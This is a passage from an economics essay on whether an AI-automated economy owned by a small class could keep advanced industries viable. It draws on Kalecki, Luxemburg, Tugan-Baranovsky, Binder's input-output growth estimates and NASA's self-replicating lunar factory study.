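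Even a 35% reduction would leave most of the demand for innovative products in place. The true difference may also be smaller. The score uses a firm's total number of patents, not patents per dollar of sales, so buying from a small company lowers the score whatever the company makes. It also counts only the patents of the firm that sold the product to the household, so when someone charters a private jet, the engine maker's patents don't count.

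However, the top 1% in these data earned an average of $546,092 a year. Luxury spending rises steeply near the top of the income distribution, so people with $1 billion a year could spend their money quite differently.

Carvalho and colleagues also built a model in which people eventually have enough of every mass-market good and spend the rest of their income on exclusive ones. Satiated customers are less sensitive to price, so firms can charge more. But in the model the lost sales outweigh the higher margins, so firms develop fewer new products. US growth per person fell from 2.13% a year in the 1980s to 1.65% in the 2010s, and they calculate that rising inequality explains 40% of that fall.

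The model assumes that only labour can make exclusive goods and that nobody invents new kinds of them. When rich people spend more on these goods, workers leave innovative industries to make them. Under full automation, making exclusive goods for owners would no longer take scarce workers away from industry, and those goods might well include new drugs or spacecraft.

### Fixed costs just above zero

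Saint-Paul also assumes that under AI, fixed costs are almost zero, so that any good with ordinary customers is worth mass-producing, but just high enough that producing only for the owners is never profitable. He says he assumes this for technical reasons, but his result depends on it. If fixed costs fell all the way to zero, the modern method would be cheaper even for a single customer, and factories would make whatever any owner wanted.

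If AI instead removes only half the fixed cost, because factories still need expensive equipment, each good has a fixed cost of 15 per 100 workers. This makes little difference to the goods that workers buy, since a 50% tax would support 6.3 mass-produced goods instead of 6.7. The problem would be far more realistic for goods that only owners buy, because a few thousand people would have to cover a substantial cost. Saint-Paul's conclusion is therefore more convincing for industries whose fixed costs are mostly equipment than for the staff-heavy industries in his model.

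He also assumes that competitors cannot use AI to copy an owner's modern method. If they could, and fixed costs were close to zero, competition would push the price from 2 towards 1. Workers earning 10 could then afford almost 10 goods without any redistribution, more than skilled workers could afford before AI. The mass market shrinks in his model partly because owners keep all the savings from AI. Concentrated ownership makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it, since a small class of owners can still compete with one another.

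### Workers with nothing to sell

In this model, AI replaces skilled staff but not raw labour. Every worker still earns 10, and all the remaining mass production depends on that income. Under full automation, robots would do the raw labour too, and most people would have little or nothing to sell.

The number of mass-produced goods is proportional to *l*, the income from raw labour. If *l* falls from 10 to 1, an untaxed economy mass-produces half a good instead of five, and total profits fall from 500 to 50. Necessity producers would then lose their customers as well. Owners would still earn 380 if AI were blocked, so they would now lobby to block it. In the example, this happens once *l* falls below 7.6. If *l* is zero, mass production ends and even a 100% tax cannot bring it back, because without wages there are no sales to workers and so no profits to tax.

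These calculations stretch the model beyond its intended use. Its production costs consist of human labour. Robots that replaced this labour would earn income for their owners, which the owners could spend and a government could tax, but the model leaves this income out. The calculations do show how much the assumption about owners matters. With raw wages in place, leaving owners out of the market eliminates the economy's less necessary industries. Without those wages, owners are the only customers left, so a model that excludes their purchases will predict that modern industry disappears, whatever owners want to buy.

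Saint-Paul's model also has no machines for sale. Every finished product goes to a person who wants exactly one, so the model leaves out buyers such as a data-centre owner who orders thousands of chips.

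## The view that owners and machines are customers enough

On one view, the owners' consumption and orders from businesses could keep a whole automated economy busy. A data-centre owner buying chips is as much a customer as someone who buys a phone. So are the company that orders machines to make the chips and the mining company that orders diggers to supply the copper.

### A king, an island and a crank

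An early version of the idea was a joke at the expense of David Ricardo, the leading English economist of the 1810s. Ricardo held that a nation should care about its net income, the rent and profits left after supporting its workers. An investor who earns £2,000 a year on £20,000 does not care whether the money employs a hundred men or a thousand, and Ricardo saw no reason for a nation to care either. If its rent and profits were the same, it would not matter whether it had ten million inhabitants or twelve million. Ricardo added, in another passage quoted in Marx's *Theories of Surplus Value*, that the extra workers would not enable the country to support one more soldier or pay one more guinea in taxes.

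The Swiss economist Jean Charles Léonard de Sismondi replied that, in that case, the only thing left to wish for was a king living alone on the island and turning a crank while automatons did all the work of England. Marx copied the remark beside Ricardo's in the *Economic and Philosophic Manuscripts* of 1844.

Sismondi was mocking Ricardo for forgetting who wealth is for. He was not predicting that the crank would stop, and there is no obvious economic reason why it should. The king pays no wages and sells nothing, so he needs no customers. But if there are 10,000 kings, each owns only a few industries, makes far more of some things than he can use, and has to sell the rest to the others, so his income depends on what they decide to buy.

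### One worker and a colossus of machines

Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky took seriously an idea that Sismondi had meant as ridicule. In a study of English commercial crises, published in German in 1901, he worked from Marx's schemes of reproduction, which are tables that divide an economy into industries making producer goods (machines and materials) and industries making consumer goods, to show whether every product has a buyer. He pointed out that machines have running costs, just as workers have living costs. When a machine replaces a worker, sales of food and clothing fall, but sales of machines, fuel and lubricating oil rise to make up for it.

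Tugan-Baranovsky takes this view to its limit in a passage that Bukharin quotes, imagining an economy in which a single remaining worker keeps "the entire colossus of machines in motion". The working class has disappeared, but companies still sell everything they make, because capitalists consume part of the output and industry uses up the rest the following year. If the capitalists prefer to save more, their companies make fewer luxuries and more coal and iron, which go into producing still more coal and iron until the deposits run out. He concedes that this might look like utter nonsense but insists that it is true.

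The arithmetic behind this view works. Suppose, as in Imas's example, that an economy can produce 100 a year with capital worth 300, and that 5% of the capital wears out annually. Nobody earns wages. Owners consume 20, and their companies spend the other 80 on new equipment. Of that, 15 replaces worn-out equipment and 65 adds to the total, so the next year's capital is 365 and its capacity is about 122. If owners still consume 20, they now have to invest 102. After ten years of this, capacity would be about 950 and the owners would be consuming 2% of it. Everything produced is sold as long as owners keep buying ever more machines to make more machines.

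Tugan-Baranovsky thought that real economies were already moving this way. In all the industrial countries, mining and other producer-goods industries were growing faster than the industries that served households, and he took this as a sign that production depended less and less on human consumption. In *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913), Rosa Luxemburg cites a better explanation by the socialist writer Karl Kautsky. Peasant households once grew their own flax and made their own linen. By Kautsky's day, hundreds of companies might contribute to a single shirt, including those that supplied the cotton, the rails and the steam engines. A growing machine industry could therefore still exist entirely to provide shirts. Luxemburg added that any society, even one that produced only for human needs, would shift work towards making tools as its productivity rose. The historical evidence therefore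 gives little support to Tugan-Baranovsky's case, which then rests on his arithmetic.

### Who is it all for?

Luxemburg, a Polish-German economist and revolutionary, did not think much of arithmetic as proof. She wrote that accumulation in the tables could go on for as long as the ink and paper lasted. Tugan-Baranovsky had argued that workers in a well-proportioned economy would produce their own subsistence and more means of production, in order to expand production the next year, when they would do the same again. Luxemburg asked who all this growing output was finally for, and why capitalists would invest if they could see no final buyer.

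Luxemburg concluded that the buyers had to come from outside, whether they were peasants, colonies or anyone else whom capitalism had not yet absorbed, or governments ordering weapons. Since capitalism kept absorbing the outsiders, it would eventually run short of customers. The dispute was also political. Luxemburg complained that Tugan-Baranovsky and his allies had set out to show that capitalism could develop in Russia and had ended up proving that it could last for ever. If she was right, the owner class in the hard case would run short of customers at once, because everyone outside it is too poor to buy anything.

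Luxemburg quotes an example from Sismondi that supports her, though she calls it rather crude. At the Leipzig book fair, booksellers traded books with one another. A bad book that had changed hands there was still unsold, because no reader had yet paid for it. The point is fair for anything that only a household can use. But a mine that buys a digger wears it out digging, and the digger has then served its purpose, whether or not any of the ore ends up in a household product such as a sewing machine.

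Bukharin argued that Tugan-Baranovsky faced a dilemma. If coal and iron are used only to produce more coal and iron, production has no connection with human wants and is pointless. If some of the coal and iron also goes to textile mills and breweries, they will produce far more consumer goods than the capitalists can consume. But owners with no use for more cloth would have no reason to build more textile mills. And even if producing coal for its own sake is pointless, it could continue for as long as someone pays for it.

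Yet Bukharin also thought Luxemburg was wrong to call growth without outside buyers impossible, because growing production enlarges its own market. It raises capitalists' incomes, uses more equipment and materials, and employs more workers, who buy consumer goods. He assumed that even the extra fuel and oil for Tugan-Baranovsky's machines would require more workers, which was reasonable in 1925. Under full automation, robots would produce the fuel, so the argument about workers' spending fails, and the market would have to grow through the purchases of owners and their companies alone.

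Lenin, whom Raya Dunayevskaya cites against Luxemburg, held that production is tied to consumption only indirectly. The whole dispute was about how indirect and loose that tie can be. Bellofiore (2022), in *Rosa Luxemburg and Michał Kalecki*, reads Luxemburg as a theorist of too little investment rather than too little consumption. On that reading, an answer to her has to explain why owners would keep investing, but it doesn't have to identify a final consumer for every machine.

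### Owners get what they spend

The Polish economist Michał Kalecki put the matter into an equation. Kalecki (1971), in *Selected Essays*, starts with an economy that has no foreign trade and next to no taxes or government spending, and adds up its output in two ways. Everything it produces becomes somebody's income, and somebody buys it:

output = profits + wages

output = investment + owners' consumption + workers' consumption

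If workers spend everything they earn, wages and workers' consumption cancel out, which leaves

profits = investment + owners' consumption

Kalecki concluded that owners' spending determines their profits, and not the other way round, because owners can decide to spend more but not to earn more. As a group, they also don't need to save up first. When one owner draws on her reserves to buy a machine, the money goes to the owner who made it, so their combined reserves stay the same.

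If no one earns wages, profits equal total output. In an economy with a capacity of 100, owners keep all of it in use by consuming 20 and investing 80. If they still consume 20 but invest only 30, output falls to 50 and half the capacity is idle, even though the machines work as well as before.

Kalecki also sorts industries into those that make investment goods, those that make consumer goods for owners and those that make consumer goods for workers. This helps to show what production would shut down if wages disappeared. Suppose that owners consume 20 and invest 20, and that wages take 60% of income in every industry. Then suppose that machines replace all the workers while the owners' spending stays the same.

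| Industries making | Output before | Wages before | Profits before | Output after | Profits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment goods and owners' consumer goods | 40 | 24 | 16 | 40 | 40 |
| Workers' consumer goods | 60 | 36 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Output falls by 60%, but total profits do not change, because the industries that serve workers lose 24 in profit and the other industries save 24 in wages. If owners kept spending as before, they would be no poorer as a class and could still buy everything they used to buy, although some individual owners, such as the owner of a cheap clothing chain, would be worse off. Owners therefore could not tell from their overall income that anything had gone wrong. But to keep all the old capacity in use, they would have to raise their spending from 40 to 100.

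### Why they might stop

In a 1967 essay, Kalecki judged that Tugan-Baranovsky and Luxemburg had each made a serious mistake but also seen something important. Tugan-Baranovsky was right that capitalists produce for profit, so making steel to make more steel is as sensible to them as baking bread, provided it pays. But he treated a possibility as a fact and never showed why capitalists would invest enough. Luxemburg had a better instinct about investment, but she wrote as if capitalists decided on it as a class. If they did, Kalecki pointed out, they might do exactly what Tugan-Baranovsky prescribed.

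Owners decide separately how much to invest, and each looks at recent sales. Kalecki imagines an economy whose companies invest 7% of the value of their capital every year. Three percentage points replace worn-out equipment, and four pay for additional equipment. Sales also grow by 4% a year, so companies can use the additional equipment and have no reason to change how much they invest. Then owners become willing to invest only 6%, and orders for equipment drop by a seventh. Because owners consume a fixed share of profits, and wages are a fixed share of income, all other spending soon drops by a seventh too. Companies now have more capacity than they need and no longer want to invest even 6%. Kalecki found nothing in this process that would restore the old rate of growth. The economy might settle at a level where it only replaces what wears out.

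The wageless economy in the earlier example would shrink a long way if its owners wanted no growth and went on consuming 20. Idle machines would wear out without replacement until capacity had fallen to about 24, of which 20 would go to the owners and the rest to upkeep. The same machines and the same appetite for luxuries could therefore lead to an output of 24 or, after ten years of heavy investment, 950, depending only on the owners' willingness to invest.

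Kalecki thought that new technology could prevent such stagnation, because anyone who invests today expects an advantage over those who invested yesterday. He doubted that this would always be enough to keep all capacity in use. Government orders can also fill the gap, and he believed that weapons purchases did this in the American economy of his time. Government orders add to total demand if the government borrows from owners or taxes their profits. If it taxes workers, they buy less, which cancels the effect. A government of owners could therefore keep arms factories busy even if nobody else had any money.

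*Short note on the supermultiplier* (2020), a commentary on Kalecki's essay, raises the possibility of a tacit pact among capitalists to turn all their savings into new capital goods. Such a pact is fanciful among millions of shareholders but less so among 10,000 owners, and a sole owner like Sismondi's king would not need one. A very small owner class might therefore find it easier than today's investors do to avoid a general slump, if it wanted to.

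### Companies that sell to each other

Most recent versions of the argument come from people who write about AI, but economists still remember the older one. Burlamaqui (2025), in *Tugan Baranovsky on Marx and on Ethical Socialism*, lists automation among the subjects to which Tugan-Baranovsky's work is still relevant.

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with software and robots because each replacement is profitable. An automated investment fund buys its shares. The families who bought the cars also disappear, and the company sells its batteries for use in trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. The whole economy would grow without producing anything for people.

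His smallest example has two companies. One uses steel to build mining robots, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. They could trade with each other indefinitely without a single outside customer. (The loop can only grow if a robot yields more steel over its working life than went into building it, and if the two companies can supply everything else they need.)

Alexander himself doubted that such a loop would come about except by accident. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones sold to those companies, and so on. A very rich person could pay for a loop that served nobody, but he could not see why anyone would want to. This is Luxemburg's question again, and it is a stronger objection to an economy with no people than to one that serves a small owner class, because owners would still want some things for themselves. Alexander suggested that with so much productive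 power and so few consumers, they might order glacier water from Pluto.

*An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand* (cousin_it, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, goes further and denies that demand is worth anything in itself. People trade to get things, not to get rid of them. Lions would provide plenty of demand for spare food, but they give nothing useful in return. An AI company can take in electricity as a person takes in food, and can do useful work in exchange, perhaps for less. The post proposes growth as a purpose for this production, since a company that owns land can produce and sell to acquire more land. One commenter replied that robots would build yachts for billionaires, and another that they would build them for other robots.

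The lion example is a good argument against the idea that owners should hand out money so that people can buy their products. In Saint-Paul's model, too, owners as a class got back only 50 cents of each dollar they gave away. But Kalecki's problem would remain among AI companies. Even though each could work and pay, they could all cut their orders in the same year because each expected the others to. In cousin_it's world, rivalry keeps spending up, since a company that stops growing falls behind those that don't.

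Readers of Binder's calculation, in which automated industry doubles about once a year, had a similar exchange. One accepted that factories might multiply that fast, but thought that people's wants would determine the rate of growth as long as people remained in control. If the economy doubled every month, this reader asked, who would be buying a car every other day? Another reader compared the situation to building automated factories on an alien planet, where the builder does not need the local animals to want the product.

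The sceptic objected that this changed the subject, because the question was about an economy under human control. The other person replied that the people in control might have arms races with each other, or try to remake the world to fit an ideology or a religion, and that there is no limit to the resources either can consume. The sceptic agreed that this was possible but did not see how it followed from economics as we know it, and added that nobody who predicts such growth explains it by saying that rulers will fill the solar system with ever larger statues of themselves. By the end, neither disputed that owners could absorb the output, but they still disagreed about whether owners would want to.

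### A large total and a small order

Total spending in an economy without wages can therefore be as high as its owners choose. But Kalecki's equation includes only the amount spent, not what it buys. Suppose owners invest 80, each kind of machine has a fixed cost of 1 a year, and half of every sale is margin. If the owners spend 10 on each of eight kinds of machine, every maker earns a margin of 5, well above its fixed cost. If they spread the same 80 across 800 kinds, spending 0.1 on each, every maker earns a margin of 0.05 and none can cover its fixed cost.

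Tugan-Baranovsky's examples, coal and iron, favour his argument because nearly every industry buys them in bulk. Cancer drugs are the opposite case. Employers today have some interest in keeping their workers healthy, but machines don't need the drugs, so owners would have to fund the research out of the 20 they consume, not the 80 they invest. Leading-edge chips fall in between. A fab that makes chips for both phones and data centres would lose most of its phone business when people lost the wages that paid for the phones, and the data centres would have to cover all of its fixed cost, which would stay the same.

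## The view that automated industry can reproduce itself

Owners can keep ordering machines only if their factories can make them. Tugan-Baranovsky assumed they could, and for coal and iron he was probably right. Binder tests that assumption for industry as a whole, using a calculation that doesn't include customers. He explains how he arrived at a doubling time of about a year in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026).

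### A two-product example

A hypothetical economy makes only steel and machines. Each machine in a steel mill produces 12 tons of steel a year. Each machine in a machine shop uses 4 tons of steel a year to build one new machine. The machines need no operators, and a tenth of them wear out each year.

With 100 machines, the owners do best to put 25 in steel mills and 75 in machine shops. The mills then produce 300 tons of steel, and the shops turn it into 75 new machines. Ten of these replace worn-out ones, so the economy gains 65. An even split would gain only 40, because the mills would produce 600 tons of steel but the 50 machines in the shops could use only 200.

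If new machines start work as soon as they are built, the best mix makes the economy grow at a continuously compounded rate of 0.65 a year, doubling it about every 13 months. Economists call this the Von Neumann growth rate, which is the fastest an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output.

Suppose instead that each machine needs a robot operator, which takes a tenth as much steel and shop time to build as the machine and wears out just as fast. The shops can then build only 68 machines a year, each with its robot, and the growth rate falls to 0.58.

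### The same calculation for American industry

Real industries buy from hundreds of others. Input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from every other, let Binder repeat the calculation for about 400 of them. If nobody consumes anything and there is no foreign trade, everything an industry makes has one of three uses:

output = materials used up + replacements for worn-out equipment + additional equipment

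*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

Here *x* lists the output of every industry, and *g* is the growth rate. *A* gives the materials and services each industry uses per dollar of output, *K* gives the buildings and equipment it needs, and *D* gives how much of that equipment wears out each year. Only one mix of industries lets all of them grow at the same rate with nothing left over, as the 25 and 75 machines did. The growth rate of that mix is the Von Neumann rate.

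Binder takes *A* from the 2017 tables and bases *K* and *D* on government figures for what each industry owns and how fast it wears out. He then replaces each industry's workers with robots and computing power in proportion to the wages it used to pay. He prices a robot body at $30,000. It works almost nonstop, replacing labour that would cost about $260,000 a year at $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in six weeks.

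The price of AI thinking is much less certain. Binder uses a 2020 estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith of the computing power needed to match a human brain. By that estimate, a server with eight AI chips, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, can replace more than a hundred workers. But the plausible range around Carlsmith's figure spans a factor of 10,000.

The growth rate also depends on how many hours a week the factories run:

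| How factories run | Rate with free AI labour | Rate with priced AI labour | Rate if AI labour costs 10 times as much | Doubling time with priced AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 1.2 years |
| At full capacity in present shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.97 years |
| Around the clock, with stops for maintenance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.88 years |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 0.55 years |

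The last row is a theoretical limit, because equipment has to cool and cutting tools need changing. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two rows.

In his August article, Binder says that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect the growth rate. This is hard to reconcile with his own figures, in which the increase raises the doubling time at present hours from 1.2 years to 2.1. Even so, 2.1 years is much shorter than the several decades that physical output takes to double today.

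### What would slow it down

Miners would have to dig poorer ores as the economy grew, and buildings take time to put up. With factories running around the clock, Binder's rate falls from 0.79 to 0.70 when he doubles the equipment needed for mining and fossil fuels. It falls to 0.59 when he adds an average delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. The economy then doubles in 1.2 years. (For comparison, Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years.)

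Binder expects oil to be the only resource that runs truly short, once the economy has grown severalfold. He calculates that if the economy gave up fossil fuels altogether, the round-the-clock rate would be 0.50 with nuclear power, or 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, so the economy would double in about a year and a half either way. These figures use projected 2030 costs, before accounting for construction delays. At today's costs, he puts the doubling time closer to two years. A reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed, so the solar figure is probably too high.

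All these rates assume that owners consume nothing. If they reinvest half of what their factories make, the economy doubles every 20 months, and so does the flow of goods and services they receive. Binder also uses a standard formula for how much a patient planner would save:

actual growth = (*g* − ρ) ÷ η

where ρ is the planner's impatience and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. His results fit a ρ of about 0.1 and an η of about 1.5, which turn a maximum rate of 0.59 into growth of 0.32 a year and a doubling time of 2.2 years. Planners who tire quickly of extra goods choose slower growth, because they see little point in being far richer later. Binder thinks competition between countries and companies would push them to reinvest more than the formula implies.

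### What the fastest-growing economy makes

The mix of industries that grows fastest is very different from today's economy. In Binder's central estimate, machinery rises from 1% of output to 17%, construction from 5% to almost 20%, basic metals from 0.6% to 6.7%, and electronics from 1.1% to 6.4%. Robots and data centres together account for only about 2%.

The growth calculation covers advanced industries only as far as an economy of this kind needs their products. It needs chips for its robots and data centres, but it needs jet engines only as far as its companies use air travel and air freight, and it doesn't need cancer drugs at all. The calculation doesn't show that the owners' own orders for drugs or private jets would pay for developing them. It also leaves out research on better chips, since Binder holds technology fixed.

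### Getting from here to there

The American economy today has plenty of houses, shops and clinics but few machine tools, so it couldn't start growing at these rates immediately. Binder models the transition with a coarser, 71-industry version of the tables. In the model, electricity generation expands slowly because it is already large and needs so much equipment. It doubles after about four years and again after another two. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

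He expects physical goods to become more expensive at first, as investors outbid one another for machinery and construction workers. Factories might employ more people during the boom. If so, many workers would keep their wages well into the build-out, so mass purchasing power would not collapse suddenly, and owners would have several years to expand the industries that supply them before those industries lost their other customers.

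Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe a similar path in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. It begins with AI systems directing human workers. Better instructions might double what each worker produces, and better planning might triple what companies get from their staff. Office workers moving into manual jobs could double the manual workforce. Together these changes would raise physical output about tenfold, with people still doing the physical work.

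Robots then take over the work, and robot factories build more robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would at first double about once a year. The final stage is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines do the building and their number might double in days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar base this range on fruit fly populations, which can double in days, and rat populations, which can double in about six weeks. They think machines of similar complexity might do the same.

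They reach the estimate of a year in two ways. First, American manufacturing produces about half the value of its own buildings and machines each year, which suggests a doubling time of two years, and they expect better management by AI to shorten that to a year or less. Second, a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 might do work worth $240,000 a year and so pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this considerably because the robots would also need new factories. Binder's agreement adds less support than it seems to, because he and his colleague Constantin Arnscheidt suggested the first method to them.

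Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to accelerate, because production usually becomes cheaper as companies gain experience. They estimate that the growth rate would double after the number of robots had doubled one to five times. This learning depends on production volume, so a small economy that built few robots would get less of it.

### Gears and chips

An industry-wide average can hide a shortage of a single part. Denain and Rivière (2026) looked for such shortages among robot parts in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI. Cameras, batteries and wiring are plentiful. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. A humanoid robot contains 20 to 40 of them. Even if manufacturers put the world's entire output of the scarcest types into humanoids, they could build only about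 500,000 a year, some 30 times as many as in 2025. Robots with very dexterous hands would each need several times as many reducers.

This shortage looks temporary. Suppliers must make reducers to micrometre precision, but they don't need clean rooms, and Chinese companies are already expanding. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10 to 30 times by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. That is still below the tens of millions in Binder's transition, but Denain and Rivière assume people run the factories, and they leave out the effect of robots building robots.

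Chips are a harder case. One reader of Binder's posts thought that the difficulty of doubling leading-edge chip output every year could be the main obstacle to doubling everything else. Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied by distinguishing how fast today's economy could grow from how fast it could grow once it had the right mix of industries. With the right mix, he said, chipmaking accounts for only a small part of the equipment required, and long construction times need not hold it back because owners can make the industry larger to compensate.

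He added that he had not studied chips in detail and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger industry category. He also assumed that AI needs about as much computing power as a human brain. If it needed a thousand times more, chips could slow growth a lot, though he expects that problem to fade as AI becomes more efficient. The reader was not persuaded and thought everything depends on whether more money can speed up a huge expansion of a very complex industry with long lead times.

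An engineer who develops AI for a Samsung chip factory in the United States expects money and machines to speed up chipmaking only modestly. In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, the engineer estimates that if human-level AI and humanoid robots arrived tomorrow, advanced chip production would grow by 16.8 to 18.2% a year over the next two to three years, compared with 14% without them. Even at 18.2% a year, output would take more than four years to double and more than ten to grow sixfold. By comparison, electronics takes up about six times its present share of the economy in Binder's fastest-growing mix.

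The two estimates are compatible because the engineer is considering the next few years, while Binder is considering an economy that has already reorganised. Together they suggest that chips could make the transition take much longer than Binder's timetable. The owner class would then wait longer for a vast robot economy, but the delay alone would not shut down existing chip factories. Those factories would face the separate problem of covering their costs without phone buyers.

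### How small can the economy be?

Binder's calculation cannot show how small an economy can be and still reproduce itself, which matters a great deal for a small owner class. Input-output models assume constant returns to scale, which means that halving all of an industry's inputs halves its output. In such a model, if an economy of a given size can double in a year, so can one a thousandth as large. The model also treats machines as divisible, so in the steel example an owner with a single machine would keep a quarter of it in a mill and three quarters in a machine shop.

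The same assumption also leaves out fixed costs. Suppose a fab costs $20 billion to build and sells $10 billion of chips a year. In the tables, this appears as $2 of plant for every dollar of annual sales. If the owners want only $10 million of chips a year, the model implies that a $20 million fab is enough. A real leading-edge fab would still cost billions, and it would stand almost idle.

Binder acknowledges that his estimate ignores the savings from producing at greater volume, and he gives this as one reason it is cautious. He is right about an economy that starts at the size of America's and grows. But if the economy shrinks to suit its owners' tastes, the same omission makes the estimate too optimistic, because each unit costs more to produce as volume falls.

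Even at full size, Binder's economy would have to make all its own parts and machines, because it has no foreign trade. American industry in 2017 bought many of these from abroad. In the calculation, making them is no harder than making more of what American factories already produce. The world economy is the only industrial system that has clearly made all its own parts.

### A factory on the Moon

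Engineers at a NASA summer study in 1980 tried to find out how small a self-sufficient industrial system could be. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the resulting design for a factory on the Moon. The factory would start as a 100-ton "seed". Robots would dig up lunar soil, a chemical plant would extract the useful elements, and other machines would cast, cut and assemble the parts. The seed would make 100 tons of its own components a year. If all the new machinery helped to build more, output could reach about a million tons a year within a decade.

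The team chose 100 tons partly because it is roughly the cargo of four Apollo missions, which a rocket programme could plausibly deliver. But some of the equipment was already close to the smallest size at which it would work as designed. For instance, an acid plant for extracting elements from the soil could not weigh much less than one ton, and the design called for two plants of 1.25 tons each. To go below such limits, engineers would have to redesign the whole factory. The team described its figures as crude estimates.

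Its main concern was closure, its term for whether a factory can make every part of every machine it contains. Freitas and Zachary (1981), in a paper on the same design, describe a plant that the Japanese company Fanuc planned to open in 1980, where about 100 people would supervise robots making other robots. To reproduce itself without outside help, such a plant would also have to make the steel, bearings and chips that went into the robots.

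Each missing part calls for another machine, and that machine has parts of its own. If every kind of part requires on average *m* new kinds, the total number of kinds is

starting number ÷ (1 − *m*)

With *m* at 0.5, a factory that starts with 1,000 kinds of parts ends up needing 2,000. With *m* at 0.9 it needs 10,000, and at 1 or above the list of parts never ends. A small error in *m* can therefore greatly change the size of the smallest self-sufficient economy. The factory must also make enough of each part, and fast enough.

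Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had concluded that some systems could supply 90 to 96% of what they needed, with the rest coming from Earth. Engineers called the imported items "vitamin parts" because the factory would need only small quantities but couldn't do without them. Freitas and Gilbreath list microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as likely examples.

Supplying the last few per cent of the raw materials also took the most processing. The team calculated that a factory could obtain 90% of the elements it needed by processing between 2 and 14 kg of lunar soil for each kilogram of product. To obtain all of them, the simplified lunar design, which used only 18 elements, would have to process 45 kg. A factory that used the same 84 elements as American industry would have to process almost 3,000 kg.

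A small economy can therefore come closer to self-sufficiency by using simpler machines and fewer materials. The lunar factory would make many of its parts from cast basalt, iron and aluminium. Advanced industry, by contrast, has come to use more materials and more specialised parts. An owner class that tried to run a very small economy might have to give up advanced products.

The team had no doubt that industry on Earth could make all its own machines, since it already does. But it concluded that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown, and that size cannot be worked out from Binder's tables. The owner class may never need to know it if they take over the world's factories and keep them busy. The minimum size would matter if owners let most of industry close, or if they split into rival groups that refused to trade, since each group would then have to make its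 own chips and bearings.

Vitamin parts, the components an automated system can't make for itself, are light, so a small group could store a large supply before losing access to the factories that make them. That supply would keep existing machines running for a long time, but it would run out much sooner if the economy grew. An economy that doubled every year would use up a hundred years' supply, measured at its starting rate of use, in about six years.

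## Whether market size depends on the number of buyers or on their spending

Even if automated industry could make every part it needed, someone would still have to cover the fixed cost of each product. Economists have two ways of modelling how much a seller can raise to cover it. In some models only total spending matters, so a few rich buyers are as good as many poor ones. Others assume each buyer wants a single unit, so the number of buyers matters too.

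### When only total spending counts

The standard model of product variety comes from a 1977 paper by the economists Avinash Dixit and Joseph Stiglitz. In 1990 Paul Romer used a similar approach in a theory of growth in which companies do research because they expect to profit from new products. Models of this kind assume that everyone divides their budget among products in the same proportions, so someone with a hundred times the income buys a hundred times as much of everything.

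If *N* products compete on equal terms, each one earns

profit = *E* ÷ (ε*N*) − *F*

where *E* is total spending on all the products and *F* is the fixed cost of one of them. The symbol ε stands for price sensitivity, the percentage by which a product's sales fall when its price rises by 1%. A company keeps 1/ε of its revenue as margin, so if ε is 5, it keeps 20 cents of each dollar.

The number of buyers affects profit only through total spending, *E*. Half as many buyers, each with twice the income, spend the same total, and every product earns what it earned before. If this were true of all goods, the hard case would pose no special problem for advanced industry, provided the owners kept spending.

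But this is an assumption. Foellmi and Zweimüller (2006), in *Income Distribution and Demand-Induced Innovations*, point out that models like Romer's can't be used to study how inequality affects the market for new goods, because they assume fixed budget proportions, which rule out any such effect.

The assumption fits a company that buys chips for its data centres better than it fits a patient who needs one course of a drug. (Someone who is twice as rich may buy a better phone at twice the price, which the model could count as two phones, but designing the better phone has a fixed cost of its own.)

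### When each person buys one of each

When needs form a hierarchy, as in Saint-Paul's model, people buy one unit of each good, starting with necessities. Suppose total spending is 1,000, every good costs 1, and each unit brings a margin of 0.6. Each good has a fixed cost of 50, so its producer must sell 84 units to break even (50 ÷ 0.6, rounded up).

If 100 people have 10 each, they all buy the first ten goods. Each good sells 100 units and earns a margin of 60, which leaves a profit of 10. If instead one person has 901 and the other 99 have 1 each, total spending is still 1,000. Everyone buys the first good, but the next 900 goods have only one customer each, so only the first is worth mass-producing.

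If everyone spent fixed proportions of their budget on each good, the same change would make no difference. The rich person would buy 90.1 units of each of the ten goods, each other person would buy 0.1 units of each, and sales of every good would still total 100 units. (A margin of 0.6 on a price of 1 corresponds to an ε of about 1.67.)

Neither picture is realistic as it stands. Hardly anyone wants 90 refrigerators, but a rich person who wanted a tenth good badly enough would offer more than 1 for it. If she paid 50.40, she would cover the whole fixed cost and the 0.40 cost of making her unit. After buying the first good, she could afford 17 more at that price, so the economy would make 18 modern goods instead of ten.

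The unequal economy can make more kinds of goods because it makes so few of each. In the equal economy, the ten goods cost 500 to develop and 400 to manufacture. In the unequal one, the 18 goods cost 900 to develop but only about 47 to manufacture. If prices were free to rise, a very small population could spend on variety the money that a large one spends on quantity.

### Tobacco and coffee in Colombia

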